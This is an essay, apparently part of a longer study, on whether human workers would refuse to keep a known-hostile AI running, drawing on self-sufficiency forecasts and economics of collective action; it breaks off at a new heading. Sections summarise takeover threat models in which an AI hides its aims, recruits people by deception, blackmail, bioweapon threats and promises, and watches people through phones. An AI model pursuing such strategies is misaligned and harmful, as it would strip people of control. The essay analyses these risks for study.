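# Would people stop working for an AI they knew to be hostile?

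## Why an AI might need human workers, and why they might refuse

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend and would reject. Researchers who study the danger worry most about takeover, in which one such system, or many acting together, permanently takes power away from people. AI systems run on chips in data centers, which depend on people to operate power plants, mine the quartz needed to make chips, staff chip factories and repair whatever breaks. Until machines can do all of that work, a hostile AI would still need a great many people to keep working. Those people could refuse, but whether they would if they knew what they were working for is mostly a question about human behavior, one that predates AI.

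### Self-sufficiency

AI systems would stop depending on human workers once they became self-sufficient, meaning that they and their machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Her test in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, starting with whatever chips, factories and robots they had at that moment.

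To pass, they would need robots to maintain and eventually replace the power equipment and the buildings around the chips. They would also need to grow. For a while they could run more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but those gains would run out. After that they would have to mine semiconductor-grade quartz, make wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build housing and find new power for the chips.

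Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires deployment as well as skill. If an AI could run a power station through robots, but nobody has built the robots and utilities still employ people to do the work, the AI could become self-sufficient but isn't yet. The workers who matter are therefore the ones in jobs that nobody has yet automated, regardless of what the AI could do in principle.

An AI that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But it could rule before then. Cotra thought it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs for them, and that AIs might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. During that period the AI would be a hostile power, meaning a state, occupier or AI that controls jobs and pay and whose success would badly harm those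 who work for it. Refusal, which is openly stopping work for the hostile power and losing the wage, could also do the most damage during that period.

Workers might keep some leverage even after AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later set out a scale based on how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it vanished. Today the loss is 100 percent in every major sector, even farming, because combine harvesters need drivers. "Adequacy" is the point where the loss first drops below 100 percent, and "supremacy" is the point where output would rise without people. Barely self-sufficient AI is near the bottom of that scale, so it would survive a walkout but could still lose most of its production.

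*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025, most of them unable to do much useful work. If robot software suddenly became good enough to set off a rush of demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière thought production of 1.5 to 3 million a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and anything above 15 million a stretch. They assumed ordinary human management and largely set aside robots building robots, so an AI in charge might go faster. But a hostile AI would at first need people to build the robots that would replace them. For production of 10 million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière estimated that it would take about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff the factories.

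### How long, and how many people

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated when AI might become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

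Cotra and Lee disagree largely about whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra leans toward brains, which AI companies are improving fast. Lee points to hands, battery life and repair bills, and to how slowly working machines spread. Six years before the exchange, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, though the company that makes them has grown a lot since. He also raised tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AIs on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

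Her own record gives some reason to take the faster view seriously. In January 2026, in a set of predictions for Planned Obsolescence, she gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5 percent chance by the end of the year. Within about two months, she wrote there, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her software engineering forecasts from the same set were much too conservative. However, Lee's doubts are about the parts of the problem that are harder than software.

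Cotra then asked about a weaker milestone, an AI population that could be sustained by a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are too scattered for a thousand. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He did not think the people wearing the earpieces would put up with it, and added, "I hope they wouldn't." They moved on to the number of workers without discussing refusal further.

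Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of humans to sustain it, and she wants somebody to track how that number shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she said, a small number of coerced people or "willing defectors" could be enough. The labor requirement, meaning the number and kinds of human workers the hostile power still needs at a given time, therefore determines how widespread refusal would have to be for Lee's hope to hold. If the AI needed thirty million workers, refusal by most of the workforce might be fatal to it, but if it needed only five hundred, it would still fill those posts even if nearly everyone on Earth refused.

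Directing workers through earpieces would make an AI employer less vulnerable to a walkout. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) treats AI-directed human labor as an ordinary stage of economic growth, in which workers wear phones or other sensors and get advice in real time. It roughly estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and people moving out of office jobs. Each job would need fewer people, and a newcomer with an earpiece could replace an experienced worker who had left.

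People already take work from AI managers. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counted more than 11,000 job ads on the site, including pigeon counting in Washington for $30 an hour. By July the platform reported more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), whose author had joined mostly out of curiosity. In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time employees for a shop, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Andon Labs, the start-up behind the shop, formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Nobody in these cases has reason to think the AI is hostile. The cases suggest that having an AI manager is not a major obstacle in itself, so any mass refusal would have to come from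 knowing the AI's goals.

### The case that an AI would find helpers

Older arguments about takeover mostly contradict Lee. For example, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky suggested that AIs could recruit people to acquire a headquarters for them, a property where nobody could switch them off. They could recruit through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. A human would own the site on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to spot.

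This argument is persuasive when an AI needs only a few people, such as someone to sign a lease or a few executives or politicians who might be worth threatening. It does not extend to the night-shift workers at several thousand power stations. Karnofsky did not need it to, since he assumed that for a long time most people would be helping the AIs without realizing it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, went further in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He first described the threats an AI could make. An AI able to make a bioweapon that could kill most people would deter governments from bombing its servers, and it could release a disease while keeping the countermeasure for those who surrendered. It could also offer technology to countries behind in the AI race, which might trade land, infrastructure and workers for the chance to catch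 up. And it could promise to treat people well afterwards, which might be true, though people would find it hard to tell. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to take such a deal. "One might hope that," Shulman replied, but he pointed out that a government that refused would have to worry that another would accept.

His historical model was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local peoples with grievances against it, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them as well. By analogy, human factions pursuing their own ends might do much of the work of subjugating humanity. The conquest is good evidence that people will ally with a dangerous newcomer against an existing enemy. It is weaker evidence about people who know the newcomer will subjugate them too, because the allies of the Spanish did not know this.

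Patel asked Shulman whether the AIs' reliance on global supply chains would make them easy to disrupt. Shulman thought it would make them only a little easier to disrupt in the case he considered central, where the AIs hide their aims and the world's ordinary supply chains build the automated industry for them. But he granted that supply chains would constrain AIs that reveal their aims early. This second case applies when workers know the AI employing them is hostile.

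### Four kinds of worker

Karnofsky and Shulman don't distinguish between several kinds of helper who would react very differently to learning that the AI was hostile. Deceived workers believe they have an ordinary employer, so they might quit if they found out. Coerced workers know the AI is hostile and stay because it threatens their lives or their families. Convinced workers also know and side with the AI, either on principle or because they expect to do well under its rule. Most of Cotra's willing defectors belong to this group. Paid workers know too, and would rather the AI failed. They aren't being threatened, but they work for it because they need the money.

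The boundaries are soft. Dismissal in a town with one employer is not far from coercion. Still, while the labor requirement stays in the millions, paid workers who know are the group on which the outcome probably turns. Open converts to a cause that means ruin for nearly everyone would presumably be few. Coercion on that scale takes guards, and the guards are workers too, unless machines do the guarding. (Shulman thinks they could, since the cameras and microphones in billions of phones would let an AI watch nearly everyone.)

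### The argument for collapse and its rival

Lee's hope, applied to these workers, becomes an argument with five premises:

1. The workers know that the AI is hostile.
2. Most of them then want to stop.
3. Enough of them expect others to stop.
4. Refusal spreads faster than the employer can buy people off, punish them or replace them.
5. The remaining labor falls below the labor requirement before the AI reaches self-sufficiency.

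All five premises have to hold. If we assume that the workers know the AI is hostile, and give each of the other four premises an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of collapse by this route is about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The forecasts also matter, because a refusal that took fifteen years to build would probably come too late on Cotra's timeline but with decades to spare on Lee's.

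Four terms help show where the argument could fail. A worker's private preference is what he or she would choose in a secret ballot. Public preference is what a worker appears to others to want, and it is the only preference colleagues can see. A worker's threshold is the share of others who must refuse before that worker will too. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If ten thousand workers each read proof of the AI's hostility at home, it would not yet be common knowledge, because they could arrive the next day without knowing whether the others had read it or what they thought of it.

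According to the opposing argument, people would keep working even if they all knew the AI was hostile and would vote for a general stoppage. One technician among millions would lose her wage by quitting, but her quitting would not determine whether the AI got the electricity it needs. She is therefore better off staying, however many others refuse. Since every worker faces the same choice, they would all keep the AI running even though they want it to fail, and the AI would not need to lie to them or threaten them.

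The two arguments differ mainly on how a colleague's departure affects the reasons of those who remain. If workers care only about the wage, it has no effect, because the money is worth as much with half the shift gone, and the technician will not reach her threshold however many colleagues leave. The workforce collapses only if people become more willing to quit as others leave, because they would be ashamed to stay, feel safer leaving in a crowd, or begin to believe that the AI can be beaten.

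## Why one worker's refusal seems to change nothing

The technician who stays at work because her leaving would not matter is reasoning the way the economist Mancur Olson expected members of any large group to reason. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest do not necessarily act on it, even when they are all rational and agree about what they want. Many social scientists before him had assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a personal interest.

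Olson's argument is about collective goods, or public goods. If anyone in a group gets such a good, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. National defense is a collective good for the people of a country, and a higher crop price is one for the farmers who sell that crop. The defeat of a hostile AI would be one for nearly everybody, including the people who had kept its power stations running. A worker therefore does best by free riding, letting others make the sacrifices for something that benefits everyone. Olson pointed out that even with patriotism and ideology to draw on, no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, which is why states tax.

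Olson thought that whether a group provides a shared good depends mostly on the group's size. In a very small group, one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone. In a somewhat larger one, members notice who is shirking, and the group may or may not provide it. In what he called a latent group, one so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone, nobody has a reason to contribute or to react when somebody else does. This weakens the hope that one refusal will inspire another. An operator who stays home can't influence colleagues at other plants if they never hear about it. But the people on her own shift would notice, and Olson accepted that the outcome depends on what members know about one another as well as on how many there are.

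Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this to uprisings. Gordon Tullock, also an economist, asked what a person gains by joining one. Simplified, his answer was:

gain from joining = (increase in the chance of success × value of a better government) + expected private rewards − expected punishment and injury

A better government is a public good, so bystanders get it too if the uprising wins. In a country of millions, one person's joining barely affects whether it wins, so the prospect of a better government gives that person almost no reason to join. Who joins then depends on private rewards and punishments.

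*Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) concludes that dictators have more to fear from the officials around them than from the public, because an official may have enough influence to change the outcome and can hope for a post afterwards. It also concludes that how badly a population suffers does not reliably predict whether it revolts. So learning that the AI's plans were even worse would barely alter the technician's decision. If her leaving had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the AI, its defeat would have to be worth $5 billion to her to justify giving up $5,000 in wages.

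If one person's refusal seems to change nothing, it is hard to explain why revolutions happen, some of them involving vast numbers of people. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) reviews fifty years of attempts to explain this, including Timur Kuran's, which starts from the fact that people hide their real opinions. It finds none of them entirely satisfactory.

### Three games

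People use "the free-rider problem" to describe situations with different structures. Courtois and colleagues describe Olson and Tullock's version as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles*, almost all current models of protest instead treat protest as a coordination problem of the kind game theorists call an assurance game. Shadmehr himself models it as a threshold public good, in which success takes a fixed number of participants.

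Suppose that refusing would cost the technician $5,000 and that the hostile power's defeat is worth $2 million to her. The tables below give her payoff in dollars, counting from zero for staying at work while the power survives. In the prisoner's dilemma, she assumes that the outcome depends entirely on the others:

| | Enough others refuse | Too few others refuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| She refuses | 1,995,000 | −5,000 |
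| She stays | 2,000,000 | 0 |

Staying is $5,000 better in both columns, so she stays whatever she expects the others to do, even if she hears that they are about to walk out. If everyone reasons like this, they all end up with zero, when they could each have had $1,995,000.

The assurance game adds $8,000 to a worker's payoff if she takes part in a refusal that works. The money could stand for pride, or for not having to explain to her neighbors why she kept going to work.

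| | Enough others refuse | Too few others refuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| She refuses | 2,003,000 | −5,000 |
| She stays | 2,000,000 | 0 |

Now she does best by doing what the others do, so the situation is stable whether everyone refuses or everyone stays. She will refuse if she thinks the chance of success is above 62.5 percent (5,000 ÷ 8,000), so news about her colleagues can change her mind.

The threshold public good drops the $8,000 and allows for the possibility that hers is the last refusal needed:

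| | Enough refuse without her | One short without her | Too few even with her |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| She refuses | 1,995,000 | 1,995,000 | −5,000 |
| She stays | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column she is pivotal, meaning her choice alone decides whether the group outcome happens, and refusing is better by $1,995,000. The prisoner's dilemma leaves this column out, which is a reasonable simplification if the chance of landing there is negligible but a serious mistake otherwise.

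### The chance of being pivotal

At these stakes, refusing pays if the technician has at least a 1 in 400 chance of being pivotal (5,000 ÷ 2,000,000).

Suppose she is one of a million workers and has no idea how many others will refuse, so she treats every number from 0 to 999,999 as equally likely. Only one of those numbers is exactly one short of what is needed, so her refusal has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference and is worth $2.

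This result holds whether the stoppage needs 10 percent of the workforce or 90 percent. Shadmehr gives a proof that goes back to Thomas Bayes. If the million workers are ranked from most to least willing to refuse, and 300,000 refusals would suffice, the pivotal worker is the one in 300,000th place. A worker who knows nothing about her place in the ranking is as likely to be there as anywhere else.

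Better information can help her. Say she expects the number of other refusers to follow a normal distribution centered on the critical number, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Her chance of being pivotal is then 1 ÷ (1,000 × √(2π)), or about 1 in 2,500, and refusing is worth about $800, which is 400 times as much as before but still far short of $5,000. To break even, her forecast for a million people would need a standard deviation of about 160. Centering the forecast on the critical number is also a favorable assumption. If she expected the others to fall 5,000 short, with the same standard deviation of 1,000, her refusal would be worth less than a cent.

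One worker's refusal is more likely to matter in a small crew. Suppose 20 people run something the hostile power can't do without, and three refusals would halt the work. If anywhere from 0 to 19 of her colleagues might refuse, with each number equally likely, the chance that exactly two refuse is 1 in 20, and her refusal is worth $100,000. However, this assumes that halting the work would defeat the power. If a halt had only a 1 in 100 chance of doing that, her refusal would be worth $1,000 and she would stay.

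Even in a crew like this, she might keep working because she expects enough of her colleagues to refuse. Suppose she thinks each of the 19 will refuse independently with the same known probability. If that probability is 10 percent, the chance that exactly two refuse is 29 percent. If it is 50 percent, far more than two will probably refuse, so the chance of exactly two drops to about 1 in 3,000 and her own refusal is worth only about $650.

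In Shadmehr's model, too, hearing that others will act makes each person less willing to act when success needs only a small share of people, and more willing when it needs a large share. He offers this as an explanation for an experiment in Hong Kong, where potential protesters became less likely to protest after learning that others were more likely to. The third premise of the argument for collapse is that enough workers expect others to stop, but this expectation does not always make a worker more willing to refuse.

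### Caring about everyone else

The figures so far include only the technician's own gain. If she also values the escape of each of 8 billion other people at $10, the AI's defeat is worth another $80 billion to her. A one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about is then worth $80,000, sixteen times what refusing costs her.

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this reasoning to explain why people vote. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the election, but a deciding vote benefits more people, and the two effects roughly cancel. Tännsjö makes a similar argument in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution* (2007), replying to Tullock and the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Allen Buchanan, who had all argued that concern for the common good would hardly affect the decision to join a revolution. Kavka expected even a huge public benefit, multiplied by one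 person's tiny chance of making a difference, to be smaller than what that person would lose by joining. That depends on the numbers, and with these numbers the expected benefit is larger than the loss.

Olson also denied that unselfishness would help. He compared a farmer who cuts production for the sake of other farmers to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. Each pailful lowers the river by an amount too small to notice. The comparison doesn't hold if stopping the AI requires a certain number of refusals, because one more refusal would then almost certainly have no effect but would have a slight chance of being the one that stops it.

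The $80,000 depends on there being far more people than workers. In Shadmehr's model, the most anyone will sacrifice is roughly the total value of success divided by the number of people who could take part. Here there are 8,000 people for every worker, so $10 of concern for each person justifies a sacrifice of $80,000. In a national uprising that anyone could join, the same concern for each fellow citizen would justify a sacrifice of only about $10. If the AI employed thirty million people, within Cotra's guess of tens of millions, the technician's refusal would be worth about $2,700, and she would have to value each stranger's escape at about $19 to quit.

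Pessimism about other workers can weaken the altruistic argument more. With $80 billion at stake, a worker who would lose $5,000 by refusing breaks even if her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 16 million. If half of the million workers must refuse, and she is certain that each of the others has a 49 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, her chance is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. No realistic amount of altruism would make up for that, but nobody could know the 49 percent so exactly. A more realistic pessimist might be 99.9 percent sure that fewer than a tenth of her colleagues will refuse, and spread the remaining 0.1 percent evenly over all the higher numbers. Her refusal would then be worth about $90. To justify losing $5,000, she would have to give those higher numbers a total chance of about 6 percent. The altruistic argument therefore holds under considerable doubt about other workers,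 but fails for somebody who is nearly certain that they will stay.

Tännsjö suggests reasons why a participant might rate her chances of making a difference higher. Her contribution may be crucial to a small group, which may be crucial to a region, which may be crucial to the whole. She may also do a task that few others could, which seems more plausible for a specialist at a chip factory than for a driver.

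People may not reason like this at all. Many would presumably treat a chance of one in a million as zero, and then multiplying it by billions makes no difference. Experiments also suggest that people behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. Tännsjö grants that only empirical studies can show what odds people give themselves.

But ignoring the arithmetic could also make people more cooperative. Tännsjö cites an index that predicts how willing people are to cooperate in a social dilemma. It is the gain from everyone cooperating rather than nobody, divided by the difference between a lone free rider's payoff and a lone cooperator's. In the technician's prisoner's dilemma, the index is 0.995 (1,995,000 ÷ 2,005,000), close to the maximum of 1, so it predicts a strong willingness to refuse where Olson would predict none. The index doesn't account for group size, so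 it may not apply to a million strangers.

### Paying people to refuse

Olson's answer to the free-rider problem was the selective incentive, a reward only for those who take part or a penalty only for those who don't. He worked this out for labor unions. When some workers strike, labor becomes scarcer, so those who keep working earn at least as much as before while the strikers earn nothing. He thought large unions survived mostly through compulsory membership and picket lines that were unpleasant or dangerous to cross. Rouanet (2024) argues that revolutionaries who use violence against their own least active members are solving the same problem.

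Unions also offered rewards. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members benefits for sickness, unemployment, old age and industrial disputes. American railroad unions provided accident insurance at a time when many commercial insurers would not cover railroad workers. Strike pay is also a reward, since it goes only to people who have stopped work.

Strike pay of $4,999 would be enough for the technician whose refusal is worth $2, and so would $3,000 if she would also give up $2,500 to avoid her colleagues' contempt. Strike pay that covers her whole loss makes refusing the better choice whatever the others do. But contempt probably grows as more people walk out, so it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which she still needs to believe that others will walk out too.

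Paying $5,000 to each of a million workers would cost $5 billion. That is cheap compared with what is at stake, but a strike fund is itself a public good, so everyone would rather somebody else paid into it. A government that the AI did not control could raise the money through taxes. Workers would have a harder time because, as Olson recognized, they need an organization before they can compel or reward anybody. He thought this helped explain why unions began in small workplaces, such as printing and shoemaking shops, and only later combined into national unions. He also thought a large group could use social pressure only if it was a federation of small groups, because social pressure works mainly among people who meet face to face. Power station crews could be those small groups, if the employer let them organize. The employer can also use selective incentives of its own, just as rulers,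 Tännsjö notes, can reward people for staying out of a revolution.

Guilt can also be a selective incentive, because it troubles only the people who stay. It requires no fund or organization. If the technician would give up $6,000 to avoid feeling that she had helped the AI, she will quit even if she is certain that her refusal will change nothing. Olson agreed that moral feelings could work this way, but he declined to use them to explain any of his own cases, partly because nobody can prove why a particular person acted.

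## Whether people take pay for work they think wrong

Olson was right that nobody can prove a particular striker acted out of conscience, but economists can offer a few hundred people money to do something harmful, change one circumstance, and count how many more accept. The results bear on the second premise of the argument for collapse, that most workers would want to stop once they knew the AI was hostile. They also give some idea of how much a wage would weaken that wish.

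### Ten euros for a mouse

In 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had people choose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9 percent of those who decided alone were willing to let the mouse die for €10, compared with 75.9 percent in a market, where participants bargained with one another and the mouse died if they made a deal.

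Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, thought the results should be read in the opposite way. Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that the effects of real markets depend mostly on the rules around them. The comparison was also flawed because people in the market decided repeatedly, while people on their own decided once. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir let both groups decide repeatedly, the difference disappeared, though Ziegler and colleagues later found a partial difference under similar conditions.

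The reasons a group might behave worse than a person alone matter more for a workforce. Falk and Szech, replying to Luetge and Rusch, suggested that people in a market see what others consider normal, share the guilt with whoever they trade with, and can tell themselves that somebody else would have made the trade anyway. All three reasons would apply to a power station crew.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the last explanation on 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. They told each participant that the mouse was young and healthy and would live for about two years if spared, and they showed a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Of the participants, 124 decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, all at the same moment, about eight mice per group. Each member could still take €10 or decline it, but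 if even one took the money, all eight mice died. (These were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

Alone, 46.0 percent took the money. In groups, 58.6 percent did, and every one of the sixteen groups lost its mice.

Falk and colleagues also asked each group member how likely it was that the other seven had all declined, since only then would declining save the mice. The less likely people thought this was, the more often they took the money (rank correlation −0.54). Among those who put the chance at zero, 17.9 percent declined anyway. From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 percent would have killed eight mice for €10 if deciding alone. So the larger harm probably did make people more reluctant, but their belief that their own choice didn't matter outweighed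 that reluctance. An AI takeover would be far worse than the death of eight mice, but the same belief could still keep people working.

In this experiment, the mice were saved only if all eight people refused, which is about as hard on refusers as a rule can be. One person's choice decided the outcome only if the other seven all refused, and with 41.4 percent refusing, the chance of that was about 1 in 480. If four refusals had been enough, each person's chance of deciding the outcome would have been about 29 percent. Working for a hostile AI that needs most of its workers is closer to the second case, but with a million workers the chance becomes tiny again.

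Falk and colleagues then replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to the charity, and in groups of eight, one selfish choice again cancelled the whole group's donation. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, knowing how the first round had ended, the selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

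In another version, 240 people chose one after another and could see what those before them had done. About a third took the money when nobody before them had, compared with about 95 percent once somebody had. Among people who went first, 43.3 percent took the money in the first round and 76.7 percent in the second. Most of those who had refused it had seen someone later in the line take it, which made their sacrifice useless. Workers who decide each morning whether to go in would likewise see that refusing achieved nothing if a few colleagues quit and operations continued.

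### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People sometimes justify doing something wrong by saying that someone else would have done it anyway, which economists call the replacement excuse. Andrew Fastow, who hid Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, said that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO", but he added that this didn't excuse him. People have used the same excuse for taking part in mass murder. German doctors who selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz often justified themselves by saying that the machinery would have gone on without them.

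There is some evidence that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway fails where people share a clear view that the act is wrong. In a working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish choice. Where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place. In the journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote more cautiously that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

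Ziegler and colleagues got much less encouraging results in markets of five buyers and five sellers, where every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total. In another, any single trader could make all fifteen, so holding back achieved nothing unless everyone else on that side of the market also held back. The last few trades earned the traders almost nothing, yet 32 percent of participants tried to make them when each person was limited to three trades, and 83 percent did when any trader could make all fifteen.

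They did this even though most of them disapproved. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself rather than give UNICEF €1.50, and people who had been through the most destructive market condemned the trading about as much as people from the other markets. Ziegler and colleagues also put together groups of people whose scruples were all close to average, and those groups traded just as much, so the trading wasn't due to a few unscrupulous people. Traders who learned that many people had been active in an earlier session became more active themselves.

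This result may be the most serious challenge to the argument for collapse. Even if the second premise is true and four in five workers agree that they ought to stop, just as many could still turn up for work.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway may also weaken the norm against doing it. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, describes an experiment he ran with Alexander Danzer on a representative sample of Germans. Participants made decisions, such as whether to fly from Munich to Paris or take the train, in which they chose between money for themselves and a donation that reduced carbon emissions. Some first read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. They made the selfish choice more often than people who had read nothing, and they also thought that choice was more common and more acceptable. But the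 effect was not significantly larger than that of plain information about the products, such as that other customers could buy them too, so the excuse may have added little beyond the facts that make it plausible.

It is unclear why the norm seemed to hold in Bartling and Özdemir's study but not in Ziegler and colleagues'. Disapproval may work mainly when other people can see who deserves it, and the traders in Ziegler's markets were anonymous. People who work at a power station are known to their neighbors, so disapproval might affect them more.

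The excuse that somebody else would do the job is also weaker when it is false. Ziegler's traders showed much more restraint when each had a quota that nobody else could fill. An engineer who is one of a dozen people able to repair a certain chipmaking machine is in roughly that position, and would struggle to believe that somebody else would do the job tomorrow. If an AI can direct any newcomer through an earpiece, the excuse becomes true for almost everybody else.

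### What employers pay for a bad reputation

Adam Smith thought opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their profession. If people dislike doing work they consider disreputable, employers should have to pay more for it, and the workers who take it should be those who mind least. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested both predictions in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*.

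They began with Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with the pay of tens of thousands of workers, adjusting for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties. On their first list of industries, an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 percent more. On a second list, drawn up by assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study, the difference was 7.4 percent using students' ratings and 9.1 percent using those of a broadly representative sample. Weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and credit were among the industries with poor ratings.

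These ratings were of whole industries. A bookkeeper at a tobacco wholesaler does much the same work as a bookkeeper anywhere, so the premium, if it is real, comes at least partly from who the employer is. The same would apply to a technician whose daily tasks don't change when she learns that the electricity powers a hostile AI. But the industries may differ in other ways that raise pay, and a correlation can't rule this out.

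Schneider and colleagues set up a laboratory labor market with 240 people in groups of six. Over fifteen rounds, participants named the wage at which they would work as an "advisor" to a stranger. In the neutral job, the advisor recommended an option that was good for both the stranger and a UNICEF malaria fund. In the immoral job, the advisor had to recommend the only option that would lose the stranger money and deprive the fund of one child's treatment, and to write that it was the best. After each round, everyone saw photographs of the others and learned who had taken work and what they had earned.

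The dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the neutral job, where wages settled near 2.90 francs. The gap widened over time, even though people who stayed out of the dishonest job could see others earning the higher wage.

Beforehand, Schneider and colleagues had used a dice game to see who would lie for profit at another person's expense. Those who lied offered to do the dishonest job 90.6 percent of the time, and the rest 61.6 percent of the time. Making no offer meant refusing the work even at 50 francs, the highest wage people could ask for and about seventeen times the going rate for the neutral job. About a fifth of those who had not lied never offered to do the dishonest job in any round.

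People in this experiment could prevent some harm by staying out, because a job might then go unfilled. In a second experiment, with 354 people, staying out prevented nothing, because simulated workers filled any of the four jobs that people refused. The immoral job involved spreading a false statement about gun violence and moving donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Anybody who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller, which the simulated workers never did. A person who cared only about the result should therefore have been eager to take the job.

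Scrupulous workers still offered to work less often than the others, 79.4 percent of the time compared with 96.8 percent, and they asked for more money. By the last five rounds, the wage was 0.95 francs, nearly double the 0.50 that purely selfish workers would have accepted. In otherwise similar markets for neutral or beneficial work, the two types behaved alike. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mind being involved in work they think wrong more than they mind its consequences.

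The Zurich result is the best evidence in these studies for the kind of guilt that could overcome free riding, because it affected people who knew that their refusal would change nothing. It seems to conflict with the results from Bonn, where people's belief in their own influence mattered so much. Both results make sense if most people weigh consequences and a minority mainly want no part in work they think wrong. That minority was large enough to raise wages in Zurich but too small to leave the jobs unfilled, since even scrupulous people offered to work about four times in five.

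### Cheap at first, then expensive

These results suggest that a hostile employer's labor costs would depend heavily on how many people it needs. Suppose ten electricians could each run a substation. Four would do it for a hostile AI for no extra pay. Another four would want an extra $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000 a month, respectively. The ninth would want an extra $20,000, and the tenth would refuse any sum.

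Suppose an AI is hiring from a group of ten people. If it needs four of them, it can pay ordinary wages. If it needs eight and pays them all the same, it has to offer each one an extra $5,000 a month, or $40,000 altogether. If it needs all ten, money won't be enough. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from what Schneider and colleagues found. If the AI came to need less labor, it could employ fewer people and drop the most expensive ones first.

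As the most troubled workers leave, those who remain are on average less bothered by the work, and their pay rises because labor is scarcer. A first wave of resignations could therefore leave a workforce that is harder to persuade to quit. Some who stay might still try to limit the damage. In the gun experiment, participants gave up money to reduce the harm from the immoral job more often than to increase the good done by the beneficial one. This surprised Schneider and colleagues, who suspect that the immoral job's higher wage made generosity easier to afford.

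### When the harm reaches the worker

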